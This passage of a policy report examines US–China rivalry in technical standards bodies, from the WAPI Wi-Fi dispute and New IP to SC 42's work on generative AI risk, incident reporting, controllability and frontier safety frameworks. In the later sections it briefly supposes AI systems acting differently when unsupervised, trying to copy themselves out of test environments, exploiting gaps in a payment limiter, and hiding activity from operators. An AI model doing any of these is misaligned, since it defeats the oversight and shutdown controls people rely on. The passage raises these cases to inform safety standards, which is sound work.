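Critics of state direction worry that it changes delegates' goals. If an employer or ministry counts the projects an engineer leads, the engineer may defend a weak proposal rather than withdraw it and lower that count. Other governments may respond by organising their own experts, until delegates judge drafts by their country of origin. Kerry warns of a "standardization arms race" and advises the United States and the EU not to copy Beijing's approach.

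Reports of recent meetings give some support to this worry. China sent 29 of the hundred or more delegates at the JTC 1 plenary in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* says the delegation completed all its "participation tasks" and lists eight accomplishments, most of them new projects, posts or liaison roles. None of the eight is an improvement to somebody else's standard, though making such improvements is a large part of a good committee member's work.

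However, SC 42's voting rules make it hard for a country to meet a target for leading standards projects without foreign help. This may be why Chinese officials mention that experts from 16 countries are working on the smart city project and that more than 30 countries joined the logistics committee. Rivals can also question Chinese-led work without leaving the committee. In Chengdu, the Chinese chair of JTC 1's subcommittee on brain–computer interfaces answered questions from Japan, the United States and Britain about the subcommittee's scope, which a group within the subcommittee is working to clarify.

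Participants told Kerry that Chinese delegates had often been constructive, and that attempts to game the system had mostly failed because committees rejected weak proposals. They spoke anonymously, and people with long careers in standards may be inclined to defend the system. But their account fits the figures for SC 42, where years of targets and recruitment have given China a share of projects in line with its share of experts.

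Competition seems so far to have kept both countries participating in standards bodies, and it has probably increased the number of people they send. It is less likely to produce good safety standards. A government that rewards project leadership gets more projects, including some that few people need, and experts have less time to review each draft. Neither country gets much credit for a careful comment that improves the other's test method.

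The incentive to take part also depends on whether an ISO standard is worth more than the alternatives. China is translating its national standards for foreign users, and in December 2025 CESI officials described a "closed-loop" AI industry in which China would supply its own chips, models and tests. The United States is trying to spread its technical conventions through exports and a coalition of partners. If foreign customers accept either country's standards directly, that country will have less need to win votes in SC 42 and less reason to compromise there.

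## What past disputes and voting records show

In 2003 China ordered every wireless network product sold in the country to follow a Chinese security standard called WAPI, trying to set a standard through the size of its market instead of through committee votes. American pressure stopped the order, and China then took WAPI to SC 6, the JTC 1 subcommittee for telecommunications. China's national body was still objecting there to the rival IEEE standard in 2022. SC 6 and SC 42 have the same parent committee and much the same rules, so this dispute is probably the best available test of whether those rules keep technical work separate from politics.

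### The WAPI mandate

Wi-Fi products follow the IEEE's 802.11 standards. The first security method in those standards, WEP, made everyone on a network share one key and was easy to break. Gao (2008), in *WAPI*, dates the Chinese alternative, WAPI, to August 2001, when the information industry ministry set up a group of companies and state research institutes, including Huawei and Lenovo, to write it. Under WAPI, a laptop and the access point that links it to the wired network check each other's identity before they exchange encrypted data.

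WAPI addressed a real security problem, but the Chinese government also used it to control the market. The government published WAPI as a national standard in May 2003. In November it banned companies from making, importing or selling wireless network products without WAPI from 1 December. It classified the encryption algorithm as a national secret and released it to only eleven Chinese companies. A foreign manufacturer would have needed a production agreement with one of the eleven, many of which were its competitors. Foreign companies expected high fees and feared having to reveal their designs.

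After complaints, China postponed the deadline to 1 June 2004. According to a timeline that ANSI published in 2004, American companies had first tried to settle the matter between engineers, and had met Chinese standards and encryption officials in the autumn of 2003. The IEEE offered to include WAPI in 802.11i, the replacement for WEP that it was then writing. When these contacts failed, the companies asked the US government for help. In March 2004 the secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice-premiers. In April Intel announced that it had no plans to sell chips that supported WAPI.

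At trade talks on 21 April, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI in light of comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take part in international standards bodies on wireless encryption, according to USTR, the US trade representative's office. Gao adds that Washington promised in return to relax some export controls and support China's bid for "market economy status" in the World Trade Organization. Besides American pressure, China may have backed down because its manufacturers were not ready. By early April only one, Founder, had certified WAPI products, and its access points were expensive and did not work with existing Wi-Fi.

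Through China's third promise, ministers negotiating over trade sent the dispute to the engineers in JTC 1. Mitrany, by contrast, expected technical cooperation to grow from practical needs and gradually ease political tensions.

### The vote on WAPI and its aftermath

China submitted WAPI as an international standard in July 2004, and a meeting in Orlando, Florida, that November was to consider both WAPI and 802.11i. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese experts. At a special meeting in Frankfurt in February 2005, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. Participants at another meeting in May agreed to evaluate both proposals side by side. Chinese and IEEE experts met in Beijing in August to try to combine them, but could not agree.

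Both texts then went to a five-month ballot that ended on 7 March 2006. By Gao's count, WAPI won the support of 8 of 30 voting countries (27 per cent), and 802.11i won 24 of 31 (77 per cent). InformationWeek gives 22 and 86 per cent, presumably from a different base. By either count, WAPI fell far short of the two-thirds it needed.

The totals suggest that the countries did not divide completely into two camps. Only 7 of the 31 withheld support from 802.11i, so if all eight of WAPI's supporters also voted on 802.11i, at least one of them backed both. The totals do not show whether America's allies voted together.

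Opponents of WAPI gave reasons that a competent engineer from any country could accept. Some complained that China had developed it in secret and had not disclosed the algorithm, so they could not rule out a hidden way to read encrypted traffic. China published the cipher in January 2006, when the ballot was already more than half over. WAPI was also incompatible with Wi-Fi equipment already in use. The IEEE told voters that more than 200 million devices could already run 802.11i. This was a technical argument for compatibility, but it also served the commercial interests of the companies that had sold those devices.

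China called the result unjust. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of spreading false information during the ballot, according to CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006). The Standardization Administration of China appealed in April and May, alleging a conspiracy, insults and threats. Some ISO members agreed that the IEEE had lobbied them intensely. At a meeting in Prague in June to analyse the result, the IEEE repeated its offer to harmonise the two standards, and the Chinese delegation walked out again. Gao interviewed seven people, all from Chinese ministries, companies or universities, yet concludes that China failed to win support for WAPI because it had excluded too many foreign companies from its development.

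WAPI survived within China. In December 2005, three ministries told public buyers to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. In a 2008 position paper, the China National Body argued that WAPI should be a separate international standard and said China would not adopt 802.11i nationally because of its "security loopholes". According to IEEE 802, the committee responsible for Wi-Fi and Ethernet, the China National Body proposed WAPI to SC 6 again in October 2009, this time as an alternative security method for the existing international standard.

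China also revived a form of the mandate. Its regulators had never approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi, so foreign makers had to disable the feature in phones for the Chinese market. In September 2009, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they would approve Wi-Fi phones only if the phones also supported WAPI. No published rule contained this requirement, according to the WTO's *Questions and Comments from the United States to China* (2009). The United States asked China why the international standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate", the test in the TBT Agreement. The 2006 vote had therefore given Washington a legal argument, but it did not keep WAPI out of phones sold in China.

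From about 2012, the IEEE regularly sent its network standards to SC 6 for adoption as international standards, and China's national body often objected on security grounds. According to Nikolich (2017), in *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session*, China would assert security problems, the IEEE would reply that it knew of no specific defects and ask for details, and both sides would end up frustrated. Nikolich, as chair of IEEE 802, invited Chinese experts to present their case in Vancouver.

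Five years later, the exchange had changed little. Stanley (2022), in *IEEE 802/802.11 Working Group Response*, answers China's comments on the latest Wi-Fi standard one by one. The IEEE rejected eleven of the first twelve. The one it accepted concerned a lost message that could leave a device and an access point out of sync. The IEEE had already begun work on that problem.

Some of the objections concerned real weaknesses. China asked SC 6 to delay the next vote because a security researcher, Mathy Vanhoef, had found design flaws in Wi-Fi. The IEEE replied that it was already correcting them, with Vanhoef as co-author of one of the fixes. Other comments were harder to separate from the older dispute. China wanted every access point to have its own identity and to authenticate devices directly, much as in WAPI. The IEEE answered that 802.11 already allowed this. In several comments, China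 acknowledged an earlier reply and then asked for the same redesign again.

If delegates vote on technical judgement, an objection should disappear once somebody answers it. These objections persisted for years, which suggests that commercial or national interests were also involved, though China's experts may simply have found the answers unconvincing. One such interest is that of Iwncomm, which owns patents it has declared essential to WAPI, according to Bird & Bird's *China Iwncomm v Apple*. Zhenhai Huang, to whom Nikolich wrote as China's representative and who by 2022 convened the SC 6 working group concerned, used an Iwncomm email address. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court upheld Iwncomm's award of more than 143 million yuan (about $20 million) against Apple. MLex's *SEP legal clash continues as China's Iwncomm takes Apple to court again* (2025) reports that Iwncomm has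 since sued over newer iPhones and iPads.

The WAPI dispute is strong evidence against the idea that these committees are depoliticized, but it is also evidence that they can keep a political dispute contained. China twice walked out of meetings, but it stayed in SC 6, kept proposing texts and later supplied a convenor. The IEEE kept answering China's comments.

### Facial recognition and New IP at the ITU

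Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that China's industry ministry, rather than its standards agency, represents the country in the ITU. Two Chinese proposals at the ITU became public controversies in 2019 and 2020.

The first dispute was over surveillance standards. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Human rights groups objected that the drafts went beyond technical specifications into how people should be watched and for what purposes. They also noted that many governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy, while campaigners have little part in writing them. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021) treats the proposed standard for facial recognition in visual surveillance as one of its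 main case studies. The press reports were about drafts and did not show that the ITU had endorsed the companies' approach. It is unclear how much of the disputed material its members later approved.

People could object to those drafts without finding a technical fault in them. An accurate, well-specified system for recognising faces in a crowd could worry a privacy campaigner more than an unreliable one. The dispute over WAPI was different because both sides at least claimed to want secure wireless networks.

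In September 2019 Huawei and Chinese partners made a broader proposal, called "New IP", for the ITU to begin work on new protocols for future networks. The present Internet Protocol does not guarantee when a packet of data will arrive. Huawei argued that uses such as remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times, and that networks of different types, including satellites, would need more flexible addresses. According to Oxford Information Labs, if the ITU had adopted New IP, the result would have been a new set of protocols that would not work with the existing ones.

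The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the current protocols, replied that engineers could extend them and that a top-down replacement would be harmful. The United States and several European governments also opposed the proposal, known as New IP. Critics feared it would move control of the internet's design from an open engineering community to an organisation of governments, and make it easier for states to cut off users. Huawei said it had designed no such controls into New IP and that its aims were purely technical.

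The ITU did not adopt New IP. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice* attributes the failure to both a lack of technical detail and political resistance. The two are hard to separate, because governments that distrusted the proposal could fairly criticise its vagueness. The paper's interviews with internet routing specialists found no disruption to traffic to or from China, so the defeat does not seem to have led China to split its network from the rest of the internet. The paper still describes the episode as a wake-up call, because Chinese equipment makers, state-linked institutes and researchers had coordinated their work closely.

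### What counts of posts, proposals and votes can show

The disputes that attract attention are unusual, so several institutes have tried to measure China's influence across many committees. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) compares countries' participation and leadership posts in ISO and IEC technical committees over several decades. China is now the most active participant in the two organisations. It holds between five and 17 times as many leadership posts as it once did, depending on the type of post and organisation, and has overtaken major Western powers.

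It is easier to multiply a number many times over when it starts low. A country that goes from 4 secretariats to 40 has ten times as many but may still run only a small share of the total. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), an earlier review of both ISO and the ITU, described China's gains in ISO as small but growing.

The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) evaluated 39 standards bodies and found that the United States held at least half of the votes in 11 of them. It also found that China's representation was far from disproportionate to the size of its economy. Those 11 must be bodies where companies or individuals vote, since ISO and IEC give each country one vote. The findings are compatible with China's lead in ISO and IEC participation, because the two studies cover different organisations and one of them adjusts for economic weight.

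ITIF (2021), a technology policy institute in Washington, examined the patents that companies had declared relevant to 5G, the number of proposals they submitted, and their activity and leadership in the ITU and 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile phone standards. It found no reason to panic in these figures, but thought American policymakers were right to watch for unfair tactics. These measures are imperfect because companies declare their own patents, often without an outside check that the standard needs them, and can raise their number of proposals by splitting one idea into several.

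None of these measures shows how members vote. A Chinese chair may be scrupulously neutral, and a country with few posts may still follow an ally's instructions. Testing for bloc voting requires records of individual ballots, and even those can mislead if most drafts pass easily. Suppose two countries each vote yes on 95 per cent of drafts, for entirely separate reasons. The chance that they vote the same way on a given draft is

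0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

Two national bodies that each vote yes on about 95 per cent of drafts would agree about nine times in ten even if they voted independently. On contested drafts, where each votes yes half the time, independent voters would agree only 50 per cent of the time, so 90 per cent agreement would be a strong sign of a bloc, or at least of shared interests. SC 42's plenary resolutions are of little use for this test because most are unanimous.

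The best-known evidence of national pressure on a vote comes from 3GPP, whose participants are mainly companies. Defense One (2021) reports a speaker's account that Lenovo backed a 5G proposal from the American company Qualcomm, faced an "epic backlash in China for being unpatriotic", and switched its support to Huawei's. Lenovo's co-founder, Liu Chuanzhi, promised that the company would not vote against China's preferred standard again.

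Lenovo took both positions on methods for correcting transmission errors in 2016, but the public outcry and Liu's statement came in 2018, so the outcry cannot have caused the switch. It could well have affected later votes by Lenovo and by other Chinese companies that saw what had happened. In the original dispute, 3GPP chose Qualcomm's preferred method for carrying data and Huawei's for control signals. Trades like this let rivals agree when neither would accept the other's full proposal.

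### What American companies told their government

In 2021 Congress had NIST study China's influence on international standards for emerging technologies. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reviewed the public comments because nobody knew how widespread manipulation was. Most industry commenters did not believe that China was manipulating international standards bodies or breaking their rules, according to an analysis by Carnegie's Matt Sheehan that Kerry cites. Kerry also quotes a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, which found "no empirical evidence" that China or any other government had "comprehensively co-opted the standards process". That finding does not rule out success in particular committees.

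In *Comments on China's Influence in International Standards Setting for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the US-China Business Council, whose members are American companies that trade with China, told NIST that a standard's fit with a company's technology can determine how well that technology sells. In later comments, the council said the existing system was well equipped to keep competition fair. It advised against a general strategy for all standards bodies and recommended that NIST determine which ones raised concerns and identify specific cases in which China had exercised improper influence.

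The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's submission *Development of International Standards for Emerging Technologies* (2022) argued that state-directed and country-specific standards are disruptive because they divide the world market into separately controlled areas. It named China among those who promote them. ANSI had made a similar complaint about WAPI in a report to a US–China telecommunications summit in June 2004. The report, drafted by American companies, accused Beijing of closed procedures and "techno-nationalism". China's standards agency responded by promising more competition in national standardisation and more cooperation with foreign firms.

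Companies have reasons to be careful about what they tell NIST. Those with large sales in China may not want to criticise Beijing in public, and those that do well in the present system would not want Washington to take it over. But they also lose money if a rival rigs a standard, so their relative calm about committee votes is some evidence that rigging is not a serious problem. Their strongest complaints, from the WAPI wireless standard onwards, have been about what the Chinese government requires within China.

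### How standards bodies treated Russia after February 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine put standards bodies under more political pressure than anything between the United States and China has so far. Within two weeks, ISO's secretary-general announced that ISO had postponed all technical meetings under Russian leadership until further notice, with the agreement of its Russian member (Mujica, 2022, *Message from the ISO Secretary-General*). ISO did not expel Russia or take away its vote.

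Some members wanted a stronger response. Standards Australia urged ISO and IEC to condemn the violence and support efforts to make Russia stop, according to Pump Industry, an Australian trade magazine. Others needed to know whether they could lawfully attend meetings with Russians. In a later letter, Mujica passed on the European Commission's view that experts could take part in ISO's technical work alongside Russian representatives, and described collaboration across borders as "a driver for peace".

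The European bodies went further. CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, immediately suspended their cooperation agreement with the Russian standards body, according to the German standards institute DIN. They also stopped joint pilot projects on lifts and lighting with EASC, a regional standards council that includes Russia and several other former Soviet states (CEN-CENELEC, 2022). But they kept their separate agreements with six of the council's members, including Armenia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, whose experts could still join European work (BMTA, *Announcements from ISO IEC CEN CENELEC on Ukraine and Russia*, 2022). The European organisation that coordinates postal and telecommunications policy suspended Russia's rights altogether.

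The IEEE had no Russian national seat to suspend. It had to follow US sanctions, which apply to named people and organisations and to certain transactions, so the legal questions resembled those it had faced over Huawei.

Russian officials used the outcome to argue that international standardisation is independent of politics. Anton Shalaev, head of the Russian standards body, made that claim and said Russia remained a voting member of ISO and IEC with complete access to their standards, according to Gostinfo, a Russian standards information service. His account of Russia's membership fits what ISO announced, but his claim of independence does not, because ISO postponed the Russian-led meetings and Europe cut its ties for the same political reasons.

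The episode suggests that a country can lose leadership roles in a global standards body more easily than membership. If a crisis over Taiwan, for example, led ISO to postpone meetings under Chinese leadership, SC 42's working group on computational approaches would stop meeting. The same measure against the United States would stop SC 42's plenaries. Europe's standards bodies could cut ties with Russia more easily because it was an outside partner, whereas the United States and China are both full members of ISO, and many more countries depend on trade with each of them than with Russia.

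### What makes a standard contentious

The dispute over WAPI escalated mainly because of market access. As a voluntary Chinese standard, WAPI would have competed with Wi-Fi and probably lost. Cabinet secretaries became involved when China made it compulsory and gave the algorithm only to domestic firms. Standards are also harder to agree on when many existing products are in use, as in the colour television dispute, because somebody has to replace those products or support two systems.

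Patents give companies a reason to keep fighting after they lose a vote, and standards for surveillance technology draw in people who object to the standard's purpose. Foreign ministries can take part more easily when a body's members are governments, but the dispute over WAPI, China's wireless security standard, shows that a fight can become political without government membership.

| Subject | Effect on markets | Patent income at stake | Surveillance or state control | Who votes |
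|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | Very large once compulsory | Yes | Fear of a hidden way in | National bodies |
| 5G error correction | Large | Yes | Little | Mainly companies |
| Facial recognition | Moderate | Possibly | Central | Governments |
| New IP | Potentially very large | Possibly | Central for critics | Governments |
| AI terminology | Small | No | Little | National bodies |
| AI risk management | Small while voluntary | Little | Depends on the risks listed | National bodies |
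| AI testing | Could become large | Some | Depends on what is tested | National bodies |

AI terminology is the least likely of SC 42's subjects to cause a serious dispute, because definitions don't earn royalties and a government that dislikes one can write a different one into its own law. A definition would matter more if several countries used it to decide which models need a licence.

Risk management is nearly as safe, because a company can follow both ISO/IEC 42001 and a national framework. This could change if a government made certification compulsory and accepted only domestic auditors. Foreign developers would then have to show their internal records to an auditor that might also work for their competitors, much as foreign chip makers would have had to deal with China's eleven chosen firms.

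Testing is the most exposed to dispute. A proof that a small classifier is stable threatens no one's commercial interests, but a benchmark that ranks commercial chatbots affects sales, and developers will want one on which their own models do well. Tests of facial recognition or political speech would also revive disagreements about purpose that better measurement cannot settle. The United States and China have the best chance of agreeing on a test if it is voluntary, if anyone can run it without a patent licence, and if developers do not have to hand their models to rivals.

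## Which parts of catastrophic-risk work could become standards

SC 42 has documents or projects on five subjects that are relevant to catastrophic risk: generative AI, incident reporting, controllability, functional safety and testing. None of them deals only with catastrophic risk. Developers and researchers in both countries have also written safety frameworks for advanced models, and these overlap enough to supply text for further standards.

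### The guide to generative AI risks

ISO/IEC TS 25568, the guide that Xinhua described in November 2026 as joint work by China and other countries, comes closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The papers of the committee responsible, SC 42, show that China started the project but that it went to a vote as the committee's own proposal. In April 2024 China's standards agency, SAC, circulated a proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), which named Qing An of Alibaba as project leader. The version that members voted on between October 2024 and January 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), listed the committee as the proposer and its American manager, Heather Benko, as the contact, with An still the project leader.

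The proposal identified gaps in the existing standards. ISO/IEC 23894 has no objectives or risk sources specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for it. Neither standard makes clear whether the model's developer, the company that builds a product on it or the platform that hosts it should deal with a given risk.

An early outline, on an ISO template, lists eight objectives, including "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". This objective covers help with hacking and information that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but also obscene content and false information, which few people would call catastrophic.

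Another objective, human autonomy, includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". The outline gives the example of a model that learns to behave differently when unsupervised because this earns higher rewards. It also mentions "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a model changes the inputs it will receive later. For example, a news app could push readers towards extreme tastes because those are easier to predict. David Krueger and two colleagues named this problem in 2020, in research on hidden incentives in machine learning. The outline therefore already contained ideas that American safety researchers would recognise.

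The outline's treatment of responsibility is more open to dispute. It says that a model's developer can do little about malicious users, so the companies that provide the platform or product have to manage them. This is partly true, since a platform can see its users' accounts and a developer often cannot. This position also suits companies such as Alibaba that let anyone download many of their models. The leading American developers' frameworks place more of the responsibility on the developer.

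Other wording could cause political trouble, such as the outline's statement that generated content needs to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws", which an American delegate would probably want to remove. The harder technical work was also unfinished, since the outline gave only about two pages to assessing the consequences and likelihood of each risk and choosing controls. The committee draft that ISO/IEC (2026) lists may differ considerably from this outline.

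### Incident reports

ISO/IEC 25870 will specify what an AI incident report should contain. It builds on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which sets out 29 criteria and lets each country keep its own laws. China is outside the OECD, so moving the work to SC 42 gave China a vote. Incident reporting needed a common form. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, a 2025 paper on the subject, found no standard terms, definitions or taxonomies in the field.

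Michael Garris, the project's American editor, says in his slides *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* that the working draft has 36 data elements, and that the largest group describes the harm. The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm", including near misses. This is broader than the original proposal, BSI's *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which covered incidents that "have occurred".

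The change matters for catastrophic risk because the most useful warnings may come before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself out of a test environment and a firewall stops it. A developer could say that no incident had occurred under the original scope, but the attempt could count as one under the new definition if a successful copy could have caused harm.

The standard will not specify who must report an incident, when or to whom. Governments can therefore agree on the form without agreeing to send each other anything. Garris gives October 2027 as the target date and has compared the draft with existing reporting systems, including those in the EU's AI Act and California's 2025 law on advanced AI.

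### Keeping control of a system

SC 42's terminology standard calls a system controllable if a person or another external agent can intervene in its functioning. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a Chinese-led specification from 2024, explains how to design for this. Its scope, as given by ISO/IEC JTC 1, covers observing a system's state, transferring control, the cost of the transfer, uncertainty during the transfer, and ways to check that the arrangements work.

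A person taking over from a warehouse robot needs to know where the robot is and what it is carrying, and the robot has to stay safe for the few seconds before the person is ready. Taking over from an AI agent running on hundreds of servers is harder. The operator needs to know which copies are running, what each can access and whether stopping one will leave a task half finished. A developer could use TS 8200 to plan a shutdown, but the plan would depend on operators seeing what the system is doing, so it would fail if the model hid its activity from them.

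Functional safety deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident, such as the sensor that stops a factory press when a hand enters it. SC 42's published report on the subject covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and ordinary safety equipment that keeps an AI-controlled machine safe. The last is the most relevant to advanced AI, because with such equipment engineers do not have to trust the model.

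Suppose a bank's AI agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 1,000, and a separate limiter misses one such attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the chance that a forbidden payment goes through is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

About 10 forbidden payments would get through in 10 million tasks. But if the agent has learned which payments the limiter misses and attempts only those, the limiter adds no protection and about 10,000 would get through. Functional safety engineers have good methods for random faults and for many design errors, but an AI system that looks for gaps in its own safeguards is a newer problem for them.

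SC 42 is turning this work into a more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's 2025 business plan, SC 42 planned to hold joint ballots with an IEC committee and Europe's AI standards committee, and to publish the series within about three years. The group responsible listed no interest in further new projects.

### Testing and the AGI entry

SC 42's 2025 plan reserved the number 42119-8 for a topic it placed at least five years away, testing machine learning systems that keep learning. By April 2026 Enterprise Singapore was using the number for Singapore's proposal on benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. The plan is therefore a weak guide to what SC 42 will do, since one member with a well-prepared proposal can change the order of work.

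This also applies to the "potential AGI related topic" that the plan put five or more years ahead. There was no public sign in 2026 that SC 42 had brought it forward. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists the main outcomes of the parent committee's May plenary, which include a project on software efficiency and a group on the metaverse but nothing on AGI. The plenary did start a survey on future work, in which members and committees could suggest the topic between 29 June and 21 August.

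The delay may matter less than it appears to, because the guide and the tests can apply to a very capable model whether or not anyone calls it AGI. But it would hold back work specific to systems more advanced than today's, such as how to test a model that can tell it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Peter Cihon made an early case for using standards bodies in *Standards for AI Governance*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in April 2019, a year after SC 42's first meeting. Cihon noted that international standards had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. But ISO's AI work focused mainly on market efficiency and the IEEE's on ethics, and Cihon warned that both might neglect responsible deployment and the use of safety specifications in basic research. Cihon also noted that leading AI laboratories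 with these concerns were missing from the committees, and recommended that they join and also develop standards in parallel.

Part of this is now out of date, since SC 42 has taken up generative AI risks and incident reporting. Cihon's idea of parallel work has lasted better. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposed several groupings of countries and judged them by three criteria. Responsiveness means keeping up with the technology. Legitimacy means that the relevant countries and interests take part and trust the result. Expertise means having enough technical knowledge to write checkable rules.

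| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, EU, UK, Japan and Singapore | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| A broad membership like SC 42's | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

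Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. SC 42 published a specification on it in September 2025, as the table would suggest. But the paper also reports that NIST thought interpretability needed more scientific groundwork, so the subject may have gone to a broad committee before it was ready.

The ratings are judgements, and events have not matched them closely. Incident reporting went to SC 42, and Singapore, a Seoul signatory, took its testing proposal there too. One reason may be that SC 42 already existed, whereas a US–China group would have needed approval from both governments. SC 42's low rating for expertise also seems harsh, since the committee has more than 800 experts, although few of them may have tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

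*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to cause harm. It finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

A verification mechanism lets one party check another's claim, for example that a data centre has not trained a model larger than it declared, ideally without revealing the model. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps for running a safety test, and is already close to being a standard. Verification mechanisms would be more valuable than protocols if the two governments reached an agreement that needed checking, but much of the technology is still experimental, and a committee cannot usefully standardise a method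 that nobody has shown to work.

By the same criteria, joint research on dangerous-capability tests calls for caution. To find out whether a model can help make a pathogen, testers look for the prompts and tools that bring out its full ability, and what they learn could help someone misuse the model. Agreeing on a common format for reporting the results would avoid most of this danger. Bucknall and colleagues were writing about research, in which partners work closely together. A standards committee that exchanges only drafts should carry less risk than the projects they had in mind.

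### Frontier safety frameworks in the two countries

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer should test for, what results would count as dangerous, and how the developer should respond to them. Well-known American examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, and the comparison here uses the 2025 editions.

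All three covered chemical and biological weapons, as well as AI that could speed up AI research. OpenAI and Google also set levels for cyberattacks. OpenAI had two capability levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI required safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, and OpenAI required safeguards during development as well.

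TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued the country's official AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework lists risks, including the misuse of knowledge about weapons and the loss of human control, and countermeasures for developers, users and authorities. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists it among Chinese documents that propose guidelines for trustworthy AI to address "technological loss of control". The 2025 version grades risk by how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, but sets no test score at which a developer must stop.

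The closest Chinese counterpart to the American frameworks is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. It also follows the risk-management cycle in ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, so it already shares a structure with SC 42's work.

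| Feature | American developers | TC260 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | The company that wrote it | Developers, users and authorities | Developers of advanced models |
| Weapons misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Mainly through automated AI research | Yes, in general terms | Yes, including deception and self-replication |
| How it marks danger | Capability thresholds | Grades of risk | Yellow and red lines |
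| Response to danger | Stronger safeguards, or a pause | Measures suited to the risk | Controlled release past yellow, suspension past red |

Results from 2025 show both the overlap and its limits. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, the Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the recent models it tested had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

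The two findings sound almost the same, but they don't show which models were more dangerous. The yellow line is an early warning, whereas Anthropic's threshold is the point at which the company requires stronger safeguards, and the two organisations used different tests. Models have become much more capable since then, which makes comparable results more important.

### Text that both sides could accept

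The developers' frameworks follow the same basic steps. A developer chooses scenarios of severe harm and decides in advance what test result would require action. It then tests whether its model could contribute to those scenarios, matches safeguards to the result, and tests again when the model changes. SC 42 could write the central duty in one sentence, such as this invented example: *before release, the developer shall record which test results would lead it to add safeguards or withhold the model.* Anthropic, OpenAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could probably all show that they met this requirement.

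Standards on catastrophic risk would have a use in American law, because California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards. In China, these standards would have to fit into a large domestic programme. A Chinese plan for AI security standards listed 43 current and proposed projects, including work on risk grading and the security of AI agents, according to SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024).

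A November 2026 report suggests that Chinese companies could accept quite specific language. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had co-leads from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the British national standards body. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. It includes deception and self-replication among the catastrophic risks.

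The report is weak evidence of official Chinese policy, since it does not represent the position of any contributor's organisation or country. Its list of contributors includes no leading American AI developer. The report also excludes military uses, as a US–China standard would almost certainly have to.

### Ranking the candidates

The five most plausible items for a common text would help safety in different ways and require different concessions from the two countries. The ranking below weighs each item's likely benefit against those concessions.

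| Rank | Item | Benefit to safety | What the United States would give away | What China would give away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation reporting | High | Some information about closed models | Less, where the weights are already public |
| 2 | Incident classes | Fairly high | Little | Little |
| 3 | Thresholds | High if tests are comparable | Some freedom over releases | The same, and perhaps freedom to publish weights |
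| 4 | Vocabulary | Low by itself | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 5 | Detailed safeguards | High | Methods that attackers could study | The same, and some open-weight business |

Evaluation reporting comes first because small differences in method can change a result completely. Suppose a model completes a step in a cyberattack in 5 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report about 5 per cent. A laboratory that allows ten and counts any success will report

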